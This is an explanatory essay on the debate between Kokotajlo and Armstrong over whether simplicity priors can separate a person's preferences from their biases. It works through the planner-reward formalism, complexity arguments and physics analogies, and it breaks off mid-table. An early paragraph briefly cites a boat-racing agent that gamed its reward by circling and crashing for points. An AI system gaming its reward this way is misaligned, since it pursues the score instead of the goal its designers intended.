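# Kokotajlo's "Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient": a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring preferences from behavior

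## What did Armstrong and Mindermann show about inferring preferences from behavior?

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals, disagree about whether this rule is enough to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that it is not in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. A year later, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that they had not shown this. He mostly accepted their mathematics but disputed much of what they had added to it.

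The paper belongs to a line of work on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores behavior numerically, and the system learns to score well. Hand-written reward functions can reward the wrong behavior. One well-known system, trained on a boat-racing game, learned to circle and crash for points and never finished the course. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses a person's behavior to infer the reward function that the person seems to be maximizing. A machine that only copies people will do about as well as they do, but one that infers their goals might do better, even in situations they never encountered.

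Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". People do not act optimally, so the usual fix is to assume that they are noisily rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones and making only random errors. But many human errors are systematic. If someone puts off the same chore every evening, a method that assumes random errors will infer that they don't care about the chore. Researchers have modeled particular biases, such as overvaluing the near future, but Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, point out that people have all of these biases at once, along with many that nobody has modeled yet.

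Why not learn the wants and the failings together, from the same behavior? That is the possibility Armstrong and Mindermann set out to test.

### Planners, rewards and policies

Suppose a person's life has only two situations, morning and evening, and only two possible activities in each, exercising and watching television. The person exercises in the morning and watches television in the evening.

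The person's *policy* π maps every situation to what the person would do in it. For a real human, that covers an enormous number of situations, most of which never come up. A *reward function* R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy, that is, if p(R) = π.

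Armstrong and Mindermann make the deliberately generous assumption that the observer has perfect knowledge of the person's policy and of how the environment responds to each action. The observer can already predict everything the person will do, so any remaining doubt about what the person wants is not due to a lack of data.

Most people would describe the example like this: the person values health, and procrastinates. As a pair, the reward function gives 1 for exercise and 0 for television at either time of day, and the planner picks the higher-scoring action in the morning but takes the easy option in the evening whatever the scores. This is the *intended pair*, the one that people would judge a sensible account of the person. (Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "reasonable".)

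Other pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. The paper gives three *degenerate pairs*, meaning pairs that somebody could build mechanically from the policy without considering the person at all. The indifferent pair combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward. In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy pair produces the same behavior with both signs flipped, so the reward is −1 for following the policy and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

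The differences show up in a policy's *regret*, which for a given reward function is the highest expected total reward any policy could obtain minus the expected total this policy obtains. In symbols, Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s), where V\* and V^π are the expected totals under R, starting from situation s, for the best policy and for π. The table covers one morning and one evening.

| Pair | What the person wants | How the person acts on it | Regret over the day |
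|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Health | Sensibly in the morning, procrastinates in the evening | 1 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Just acts this way | 0 |
| Greedy | To do whatever the policy prescribes | Takes the best action every time | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything except what the policy prescribes | Takes the worst action every time | 2 |

All four pairs predict the person's behavior perfectly, but an assistant trying to maximize the person's reward would act very differently depending on which pair it used. Under the intended pair, it would help the person to exercise in the evening too. Under the indifferent pair, nothing it did would matter. Under the greedy pair, it would hold the person to their current routine forever. Under the anti-greedy pair, it would reverse the routine, with television at breakfast.

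### Any reward function fits any behavior

These four are a small sample. Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that sends every reward function to π. So behavior alone rules out no reward function whatever. A hunger for fame or a hatred of furniture would be as compatible with the morning run as a love of health is, given a suitably strange planner. (The theorem has a second half, which is even easier: for any planner that can produce π at all, there is some reward function from which it does so.)

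Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. To infer what a person wants from their behavior, an observer needs a premise about how that person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone cannot provide.

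Inverse reinforcement learning already had milder ambiguities. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, is harmless because the same actions stay best. A less trivial ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the agent's planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that a noisily rational agent's behavior determines its reward only up to a "shaping" term, however much data the observer has from one environment. Shaping gives the agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves, so its choices never change. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), watching the same agent in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions determines the reward up to an added constant. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 1 in this way, because a planner that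 ignores its input can reproduce the person's behavior in every environment.

Could an assistant that does not know the reward function at least play safe? Only up to a point. The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, whatever policy π the assistant follows,

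max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

For any policy, there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as the worst result possible for any policy and reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse, as the two-situation example can illustrate. Suppose the assistant now decides how the person spends the day. Let R give 1 for exercise and −1 for television, both morning and evening. The best possible day scores 2 and the worst −2, so the greatest possible regret is 4. Let V be the assistant's expected score under R, whatever it does. Its expected score under the reversed reward −R is then −V. Its regret is 2 − V under R and 2 + V under −R. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. The assistant can keep its worst-case regret to exactly 2 by tossing a coin for every choice, but this does little to help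 the person.

One NeurIPS reviewer thought that adapting the bound from Everitt and colleagues had taken little work, and urged Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize the part about simplicity (NeurIPS, 2018).

### Why simplicity leaves the degenerate pairs standing

Results of this kind usually no longer hold once we add a preference for simple hypotheses. For example, we can't infer anything about the future from the past without assumptions, but we can make predictions if we prefer simple laws. So the obvious next step is to choose the simplest pair compatible with the behavior.

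Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a very short program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s (Bédard, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, though a search through programs can keep finding better upper limits, as *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes. The lack of a general algorithm does not prevent using the measure in an argument about what the razor would pick in principle.

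Any program that outputs a compatible planner-reward pair becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs can be built from the policy with very little extra code, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

To make "very short" precise, the paper lists six basic operations:

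- apply a planner to its reward function, which gives a policy;
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always outputs it;
- turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise;
- attach the zero reward to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function;
- flip the signs of both planner and reward.

Each of these functions takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that runs through the available actions and remembers the best one so far. Chaining the functions turns any compatible pair into three others. Extracting the pair's policy, turning it into the indifferent planner and attaching the zero reward gives the indifferent pair. Turning the same policy into a reward function and attaching the greedy planner gives the greedy pair, and flipping the greedy pair's signs gives the anti-greedy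 pair.

A programming language L is *c-reasonable* if each of these three chains, and the sign flip by itself, raises the complexity of any pair by at most c bits. Formally, K(F(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and each of the four transformations F, where K is Kolmogorov complexity measured in L.

Proposition 7 follows almost immediately. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy has a shortest program of m bits. In a c-reasonable language, applying the chain that produces the indifferent pair gives a result with complexity at most m + c. The indifferent pair is also compatible with the policy, so its complexity is at least m. It is therefore within c bits of the minimum, and the same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. If a human policy takes billions of bits to write down and c is a few hundred, the gap is tiny by comparison.

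Proposition 8 concerns the intended pair itself. The negative of a planner p is the planner −p for which −p(R) = p(−R), so −p returns for each reward function the policy that p returns for its negative. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy π, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) is compatible too. Flipping the signs adds at most c bits of complexity, and flipping them back also adds at most c bits, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c bits.

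The twin is an unpleasant thing to be unable to exclude. In the running example it describes somebody who dislikes exercise and wants to spend the whole day in front of the television. The evening, which looked like a lapse, is now the one part of the day that goes to plan, and the morning run is the mistake. An assistant that believed this would try to put a stop to the run. (Whether an inability to separate such twins would discredit Occam's razor everywhere, in physics for example, became part of the later dispute.)

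### The choice of programming language

These complexities are relative to a language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their conclusion is plainly false in some languages. For example, a language could use the symbol "0" for the intended pair and require an extremely long program for every other pair. The standard reassurance is that switching languages changes an object's complexity by at most the length of a translator between them. This bound is the same for all objects, but it can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages.

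Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much a string's complexity can depend on the choice of computer. If a string records a million coin tosses, its shortest program on a natural computer will be about a million bits long. But we can build a second computer that prints the string when given the program "0", and that runs any program beginning with "1" by dropping the 1 and behaving like the natural computer. Both machines can compute everything computable, yet the string's complexity is about a million bits on the first and one bit on the second. Müller tried to find a principled way to discount the contrived machine by giving less weight to computers that are hard for others to imitate, but proved that this scheme yields no answer across all computers. He also argued that any other attempt would fail.

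Whether a language is "reasonable" in Propositions 7 and 8 is a matter of judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a reasonable language as one whose c "we feel is intuitively low enough". The reviewer who had been unimpressed by the regret bound also complained that the constant in an earlier draft could be large and asked for an upper limit on it, but the published version gives none. This seems a small worry for languages that people actually use, since the six operations are easy to program, but no theorem backs that judgment.

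Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. A measure that also counts running time might penalize the greedy pair, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent pair's planner ignores the reward and runs the policy only once. Requiring a simple reward function does not rule out the indifferent pair, and requiring a simple planner does not rule out the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but two of them can be combined to meet that requirement, for example by treating the person as indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the evenings. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reposted Armstrong's earlier account of the result, found it suggestive but noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to every technique that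 machine-learning engineers use to favor simple models.

### From proof to conjecture

The proofs show that behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function, that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and that the intended pair and its twin are about equally complex. They do not show whether the intended pair is more complex than the simplest compatible pair, or by how much. Yet the paper's main claim depends on the intended pair being much more complex than the degenerate ones. Later researchers tend to cite both the proofs and the main claim as settled. Schwarzer and colleagues, for example, cite the paper as showing that a preference for simplicity cannot in general recover what an agent wants.

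Armstrong and Mindermann leave the missing piece as a conjecture. Conjecture 9 is that, in a reasonable language, the complexity of the intended pair is not close to the minimum among the pairs compatible with a human policy. They offer no proof, partly because "reasonable pair" has no formal definition, and writing one would probably require solving the original problem. They give three qualitative arguments. First, the intended pair is very complex, more so than it feels to us, because it has to specify the exact size of every bias in every situation. Second, the pair contains information the policy lacks, because even someone who knew the whole policy would have to make many further choices to pick out an intended pair, and people make those choices differently across cultures and even from one round of questioning to the next. Third, philosophers, economists and, more recently, machine-learning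 researchers have looked for a simple route from behavior to preferences, and nobody has found one.

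## Could the sensible explanation also be the simplest one?

Kokotajlo posted his reply on the forum LessWrong, and Armstrong answered in the comments. Kokotajlo challenged Conjecture 9, the unproved claim that the intended pair is well above the minimum complexity. He thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given no good reason to believe it. In his view, they had to rule out what he called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, the claim that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy.

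The person who exercises in the morning and watches television in the evening might have a policy that covers many thousands of situations. On some evenings they would go for a run, depending on how they slept, the weather and whether a friend was coming along. A program could output this policy from a long table with one entry per situation. A much shorter program might encode how much the person values health and how fast their resolve fades as they tire, and calculate every entry from that. If no program is shorter than that one, the hypothesis is true of this person.

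The indifferent pair has to contain the policy, because its planner outputs the policy whatever the reward. In this case, the shortest way to include it is the program about health and fading resolve. So the indifferent pair amounts to "wants nothing, and does whatever a health-loving procrastinator would do", which is the intended pair with some extra code around it. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs contain the policy too, so they are also slightly longer than the intended pair. Proposition 7 allows this because it only puts the degenerate pairs within c bits of the minimum, and it would also hold if the intended pair were a million bits longer than all of them.

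### Complex compared with what?

Armstrong and Mindermann first argue against this possibility on the grounds that the intended pair is very complex. Their main example is anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a judgment. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair would have to explain, for instance, why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

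Kokotajlo replied that this argument is incomplete at best. A brain is a huge, messy neural network in a varied environment, so the policy is bound to be complex too, and the argument has to show that the intended pair is *more* complex than the simplest way to generate the policy. The anchoring example supports him. How far an irrelevant number moves someone's bid for chocolate is a fact about behavior, so every compatible pair has to reproduce it, including the degenerate ones. The intended pair adds only the claim that this movement is a mistake.

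Kokotajlo summarized the next argument this way: the pair contains more information than the policy, so it should be more complicated. He answered that *every* way of generating the policy contains more information than the policy, because many programs produce the same output and each one includes details that the output does not determine. In the comments he compared a long row of nines with a phrase like "20 digits of 9's". The phrase is shorter, even though it contains information that the row does not, such as the spelling of "digits".

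The mathematics supports his general point. Let x\* be the shortest program that outputs x. Grünwald and Vitányi's *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that x\* provides more information than x. Running x\* gives x, and counting its bits gives the complexity of x, which no algorithm can compute from x alone in general. Yet x\* is no more complex than x, apart from a constant. However, the only extra information is the complexity of x, a single number that takes a few dozen bits for a policy of a billion bits.

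The paper's argument is stronger than Kokotajlo's summary of it. Section 6.2 rests on the choices that even full knowledge of the policy leaves open, and cites studies in which people made them differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. So a particular pair would contain information about the culture and personality of whoever drew it up, and even about how they were asked. If those choices really add thousands of bits to what the policy determines, the intended pair is more complex than the policy, and pointing out that all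 programs contain extra information does not answer the argument.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that these choices add thousands of bits. Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, so if all the disagreement were over which of a thousand candidate accounts is right, and a short program could list those accounts from the policy, naming one would take about ten bits. The total would be large only if there were many independent choices, such as a separate ruling on each of a thousand habits. The studies show that people's judgments vary, but they don't measure how much information the variation contains. And if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, no choices are needed, because "the simplest pair" already identifies the right pair and people who disagree with it are making errors.

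The remaining argument is that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behavior. Kokotajlo answered that physicists have not finished their search either, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor fails in physics.

### The bias function

Armstrong agreed in the comments that the paper supports its claim that the degenerate pairs have near-minimal complexity much better than its claim that the intended pair is more complex. Two bits of information would be enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs, but he worried that others almost as degenerate would take their place. By the time someone had added enough information to exclude those too, he thought, they would have written the intended pair by hand. Kokotajlo replied that if the intended pair is the simplest, nothing more complex needs to be excluded.

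Armstrong's main reply was about biases. Any planner-reward pair determines a *bias function*, which gives for every situation the amount by which the person's action falls short of what the reward function recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper, had used this function, in effect

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over a of R(s, a),

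where s is a situation and a ranges over the available actions. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 everywhere. For the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. For the intended pair in the two-situation example, it is 0 in the morning and −1 in the evening, and for a real human it would take a different value in almost every situation. (Some of those values would not be biases in the ordinary sense. B looks only at the immediate reward, so a person who sensibly gives up something now for a greater benefit later gets a negative score too.)

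Anyone who has the intended pair can calculate both the policy and this complicated bias function from it, so the pair must be at least about as complex as the two together. A degenerate pair only has to account for the policy and a constant. Armstrong compared the pairs to two zip files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and perhaps a small blank image, and the second unpacks into the same picture and another, detailed one. If the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the shared one, the second file has to be larger.

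Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If the hypothesis is true, the intended pair is about as complex as the policy alone. The policy and the bias function together are then also about as complex as the policy alone, so the bias function adds almost no complexity. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy, but he thought that this claim needed support and that people's failure to find one was evidence against it.

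The dispute predates Kokotajlo's post. The earlier version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper included a theorem that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits more complex than the policy, where C is a constant for the language, and the intended pair is at most C bits simpler than the policy and bias function combined. The theorem then *assumes* that the policy and bias function combined are more than 5C bits more complex than the policy alone, from which the result follows. One NeurIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, and thought the 5 looked contrived to make the proof work. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing when they responded, and raised the score. The published version replaces the theorem with Conjecture 9.

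### How much does the policy leave open?

A standard identity shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. In the form that *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives for any two objects, applied here to the policy π and the bias function B, it is

K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π\*) + O(1).

K(B | π\*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the bias function when given π\*, the shortest program for the policy. O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed constant however large the objects are.

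Since the intended pair determines both π and B, its complexity is at least K(π) + K(B | π\*), up to a constant. The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis implies that its complexity is K(π), also up to a constant. Both can be true only if K(B | π\*) is small. So a bias function with a lot of independent content would refute the hypothesis, as Armstrong says, but Kokotajlo is right that a complicated one need not. B can take billions of bits to write out, provided a short program can compute it from π\*. If the hypothesis is true, such a program exists, because π\* works by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function, and a short program can extract both and compare them.

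Armstrong had come close to this in a footnote to one of his comments. If n programs output the policy and are no longer than the shortest program for the policy and bias function together, log₂ n extra bits are enough to pick out the one that also outputs the biases. When the combined program is barely longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, n is small, so few extra bits are needed to get the biases from the policy.

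This makes the argument from failure look weak. Grünwald and Vitányi use a short recipe in a proof to find π\* from the policy and its complexity. The recipe runs all programs side by side and stops at the first one of the right length that outputs the policy. It takes only a few lines to write down, but for a policy with a complexity of a billion bits there are up to 2 to the power of a billion programs to try. An economist could not have carried it out, and in any case nobody has ever had a complete human policy to start from. So if the hypothesis were true, there would be a short route from policy to biases that no human could follow. *Two heads are better than two tapes* makes the same point about a close relative of the identity, which "says nothing at all" about how hard it is to compute one string from another. Centuries of failure are evidence against a short route that is also quick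 to run, but only weak evidence against a short route that takes too long to run.

None of this is evidence for the hypothesis. Kokotajlo offered no calculation showing that K(B | π\*) is small, and said repeatedly that he did not believe the hypothesis.

In 2021, Armstrong published a shorter version of the argument, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He wrote that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so anyone who wants to infer them has to get the extra information from normative assumptions. When a commenter asked whether this was true, the answer was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all human behavior and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But a reward function that makes every human action rational has to contain the policy, and the shortest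 way to write the policy might still involve the biases. Armstrong states the disputed premise more clearly in the 2021 version but adds no support for it.

A follow-up post, *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, describes the idea using an auction. A buyer values one kind of chocolate at €40 and another at €30, and is prone to anchoring. The auction's rules make it best to bid one's true valuation, but the anchor distorts the bids. If the buyer bids €43 for the first kind after hearing a high number, the buyer may value it at €40 and have a bias of €3, or may actually want chocolate more after hearing high numbers. An observer needs something beyond the bids to decide. The example illustrates well why extra information is necessary, but choosing between two readings takes one bit, and Conjecture 9 requires the amount of extra information to be large.

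### Very short programs that take forever to run

Kokotajlo himself doubted the hypothesis for a different reason. Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that producing an object from its shortest description may take an extremely long time. Suppose a universe with fairly simple laws eventually produces intelligent beings who run enormous simulations, including one of our universe, and write Kokotajlo's policy somewhere in giant flaming letters. The program "simulate that universe until flaming letters appear, then read them out" could be very short. If it is shorter than any description of Kokotajlo's wants and failings, as it might well be, the hypothesis is false.

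The example adapts a known worry that the *universal prior* is "malign". This prior gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, and some of the shortest programs may simulate worlds whose inhabitants have reasons to manipulate whoever relies on the prior. Kokotajlo suggested that a *speed prior*, which also penalizes running time, would be a more natural choice for explaining a finite mind.

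Armstrong answered that the paper's argument covers speed priors too. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, which add the lengths of the programs for the planner and the reward function to either the running time or its logarithm. They state in Proposition 10 that the indifferent pair stays close to the minimum under both. The greedy pair runs the policy repeatedly, which would increase its total, but Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting planners read the reward function's source code. A modified greedy planner can then detect that the code is just a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy only once.

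Kokotajlo accepted this, but it only concerns the degenerate pairs. The intended pair might still be the *fastest* short way to generate the policy. Proposition 10 does not exclude this, just as Proposition 7 does not exclude the original hypothesis. The choice between the two measures matters more for the flaming letters. If the simulation takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, the logarithm of its running time adds only 300 bits to its complexity, which is negligible next to a policy of billions of bits. The running time itself would add 2³⁰⁰, making the simulation far too complex to be the simplest explanation.

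Another commenter, who thought the speed prior was no better than the ordinary one, argued more generally that a huge number N of planner-reward pairs must have about the same complexity as the correct one. Unless being correct and being simplest are nearly the same thing, the chance that the correct pair is the simplest is about 1/N, or practically zero. Kokotajlo replied that pairs with similar complexity are not equally complex. Adding a small twist to any theory gives another that is almost as simple, but someone searching for the simplest theory will not choose the twisted one, because it contains the original and something more.

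Under the universal prior, a twist that adds ten bits to a pair's description cuts the pair's weight by a factor of about a thousand, but there may be a thousand such twists, so the rivals together could outweigh the intended pair. A bound in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* implies that the weights of all the pairs compatible with a policy, however many there are, add up to at most a fixed multiple of 2^(−K(π)). If the hypothesis is true, the intended pair's weight is at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(π)), so its share of the total cannot shrink toward zero as rivals multiply. The guaranteed share may still be very small. If the constants total 20 bits, it is about one in a million.

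## Would the same argument defeat Occam's razor in physics?

Kokotajlo's other objection was that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. If it works for preferences, he wrote, it probably works just as well for the laws of physics, where most people think choosing the simplest theory is sensible.

Let E be the complete sequence of events in the universe. Physicists try to explain E with the initial conditions C, which describe how the universe began, and the laws L, a function that takes initial conditions and returns a complete sequence of events. The pair fits if L(C) = E, just as a planner and a reward function fit a person if p(R) = π.

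Degenerate pairs are as easy to build in physics as they were for people. In one, C is an empty void and L is the rule "and then E happens". In another, C already contains every event in E, and L does nothing. One commenter expected the true laws to beat these easily given enough data, since a full record of events takes far more space than a few equations. But the degenerate laws can replace the full record with the instruction "whatever the true laws would produce from the true conditions, that happens", which is only slightly longer than the true theory.

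The three arguments for Conjecture 9 carry over as well. The true laws and conditions are complicated, and physicists have not finished looking for them. They also contain information that E lacks. For example, E can't settle whether the laws include a clause that creates infinite energy during some interaction so rare that it never happens. Kokotajlo allowed that Occam's razor might really be insufficient in physics, but he doubted that many philosophers of science would be persuaded by this route. (They do argue about it on other grounds. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply to a philosopher who thinks that a well-known family of learning algorithms gives us no reason to prefer simple hypotheses.)

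### Do physicists need to split anything?

Armstrong replied that physicists have an easier problem. They want to model what happens in the world and what would happen in other possible worlds. The equivalent for a person is knowing their policy, and splitting that policy into preferences and failings is a separate step. As a quick check, he suggested imagining unlimited data and reasoning ability. Physicists could then solve their problem, but someone trying to work out a person's preferences would still have decisions to make.

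Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) similarly write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, for practical purposes, a scientific model matters only for its predictions. Armstrong argues in his post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that preferences are different, because we attribute them to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict people better. A commenter under Kokotajlo's post wrote that the scientist in L(C) = E wants E, so a bizarre pair that yields the right E will do, whereas the assistant in p(R) = π wants R.

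Kokotajlo answered that scientists make predictions but also ask *counterfactual* questions, about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose someone asks whether posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. The normal method is to change the conditions, keep the laws fixed and see what follows. But if the conditions are empty and the laws just list E, changing the conditions makes no difference, so posting the codes looks safe. In the other degenerate pair, the conditions list the events and the laws do nothing. A scientist could add the posting to the list, but the rest of the list would stay the same. So even someone who already knew everything that would ever happen would need the right split between conditions and laws to answer counterfactual questions.

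This is a good reason to want more than a list of events, but it only partly answers Armstrong. He had included counterfactuals in what physicists model, and a policy also covers situations that never come up. The counterpart of the policy in physics is therefore L rather than E, since L is just the full map from every possible starting condition to the history that would follow. A scientist who has that map can answer the question about the launch codes, whereas an observer who knows someone's whole policy still can't tell whether television in the evening is a lapse.

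The commenter who had put the contrast in symbols doubted that counterfactuals require the split. Rathmanner and Hutter describe how to turn a question about a function into one about a sequence. To estimate f at a new point, one lists each known input followed by its output, adds the new input at the end, and predicts what comes next. For the launch codes, the commenter proposed giving a sequence predictor everything observed so far, followed by a video of the codes being posted on the internet, and having it predict what follows. The predictor would need a program that can take in new information, but that program would not have to be divided into laws and conditions.

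The method applies most directly to what would happen if someone posted the codes now, so to ask about 1995, we would have to cut off the history at that year. It also works only if the history contains enough examples of how some events depend on others.

### Many inputs, or only one

As another commenter pointed out, the laws of physics don't only turn C into E. They also take events as input and give further events as output, so E contains a huge number of inputs and outputs of the same function. Someone who drops a ball from one meter and then from two has tested the law of falling on two inputs. A law that gave the same output whatever the height would fail the second test.

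The indifferent planner also gives the same answer whatever its input, but no observation of the person can show it to be wrong in this way. A planner takes an entire reward function and returns an entire policy. We see one policy and never the reward function that produced it. The commenter concluded that we would have to watch the same planner work on other rewards to infer both the planner and the reward function correctly. We could try to supply a new reward by paying someone to exercise in the evening, but we would have to assume how much the person wants the money.

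Participants in the thread also disagreed about whether experiments count as counterfactuals. One side held that every experiment answers a "what if" question, and the other that an experiment, like any other observation, only shows what happens in the actual world. The disagreement makes little difference here, because either way each experiment gives the laws a new input and lets the physicist see the output.

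This reply weakens the analogy the most. Physicists can test the laws separately from the initial conditions of the universe, but observing behavior never lets us test the planner separately from the reward function. Another commenter suspected a deeper difference. If counterfactual reasoning works in physics, that is probably because the world really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the input. The commenter would be "astonished" to find that people really have a reward function in their heads that drives what they do.

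None of this repairs the three arguments for Conjecture 9, though, because all three also apply to the true theory of physics, which could still be the simplest theory that fits the data. Kokotajlo agreed that separating laws from initial conditions is much simpler than separating wants from failings, but said that his argument did not depend on this. He is right if his argument is read as a criticism of those three.

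### The sign-reversed twin

Armstrong had another argument, which doesn't depend on Conjecture 9. By Proposition 8, reversing the signs of both planner and reward function gives a pair that fits the policy and is about as complex as the original. He concluded that Occam's razor can't distinguish the intended pair from its negative.

Kokotajlo replied that every theory has a twin like this, made by applying a simple function that reverses the theory's parts so that the changes cancel out. In physics, one could reverse the sign of every number in the initial conditions and add a line to the laws that first reverses them all back. Kokotajlo argued that if twins made the razor useless for preferences, they would make it useless for everything, and since it is clearly useful, Armstrong must be wrong. Armstrong agreed that the razor is useful elsewhere but concluded that preferences must be a different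 kind of case.

He did not explain the difference in that exchange, but he did in another post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. It describes a rival to general relativity called Angel General Relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probability. Occam's razor favors Einstein's version, but the choice makes no difference to predictions.

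Armstrong separates two uses of the razor. One is to choose between theories that will always agree, like these two. The other, which physics depends on, is to choose between theories that agree on the data so far but may disagree later. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of predicting the color of the next raven when every raven so far has been black. They note that a preference for simple theories, together with the assumption that the world has some structure, is enough to prove that learning from experience works. Twin theories don't prevent this, because both predict the same color. The razor could therefore be unable to separate any physical theory from its twin and still be just as useful, which undercuts Kokotajlo's claim that Armstrong's argument would make it useless.

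A commenter under Kokotajlo's post made much the same point about quantum mechanics. Events that seem random might be truly random, follow from hidden causes, or have been on a fixed list since before the universe began. The commenter was happy to leave this open in physics, but not in accounts of what people want.

With preferences, explanations that predict the same behavior can lead to very different outcomes once an AI system acts on them. One example, from the comments on Armstrong's angel post, is a person who drinks a lot of coffee. They might prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it, in which case an AI system should help them cut down. But the system could use similar reasoning to conclude that *not* taking heroin might be the mistake, since after trying it the person would be happy and would act like someone who wants it. Each account can fit everything the person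 does, given a suitable model of their irrationality.

(There is an odd exception on the physics side. As a commenter noted, an agent that cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory it believed.)

Kokotajlo's point that similar complexity is not equal complexity also applies to twins, since a search for the simplest theory should find the original first. That seems right for the physics twin above, which has an extra line in its laws, but it is less clear for people. In the running example, the intended planner picks the higher-scoring activity in the morning and the easy option in the evening. The description of its negative changes only "higher" to "lower", so it is no longer than the original. Proposition 8 limits the difference in complexity between the twins but doesn't establish which is simpler.

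### What a few bits are worth

The following example shows how much this matters, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any of the participants. Suppose an assistant gives each pair a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the pair's complexity in bits, and then tries to maximize the weighted average of the reward functions.

Take just the intended pair, with reward function R, and its twin, with reward function −R. If the twin is 5 bits longer, the odds are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, in favor of the intended pair. Since both predict the same behavior, watching the person for another decade would leave the odds at 32 to 1. The averaged reward is

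(32/33) × R + (1/33) × (−R) = (31/33) × R ≈ 0.94R.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best, so the assistant encourages the evening run, just as it would if it were sure of R.

| Twin compared with the intended pair | Odds for the intended pair | Averaged reward | What the assistant does about exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits longer | 32 to 1 | 0.94R | Encourages it |
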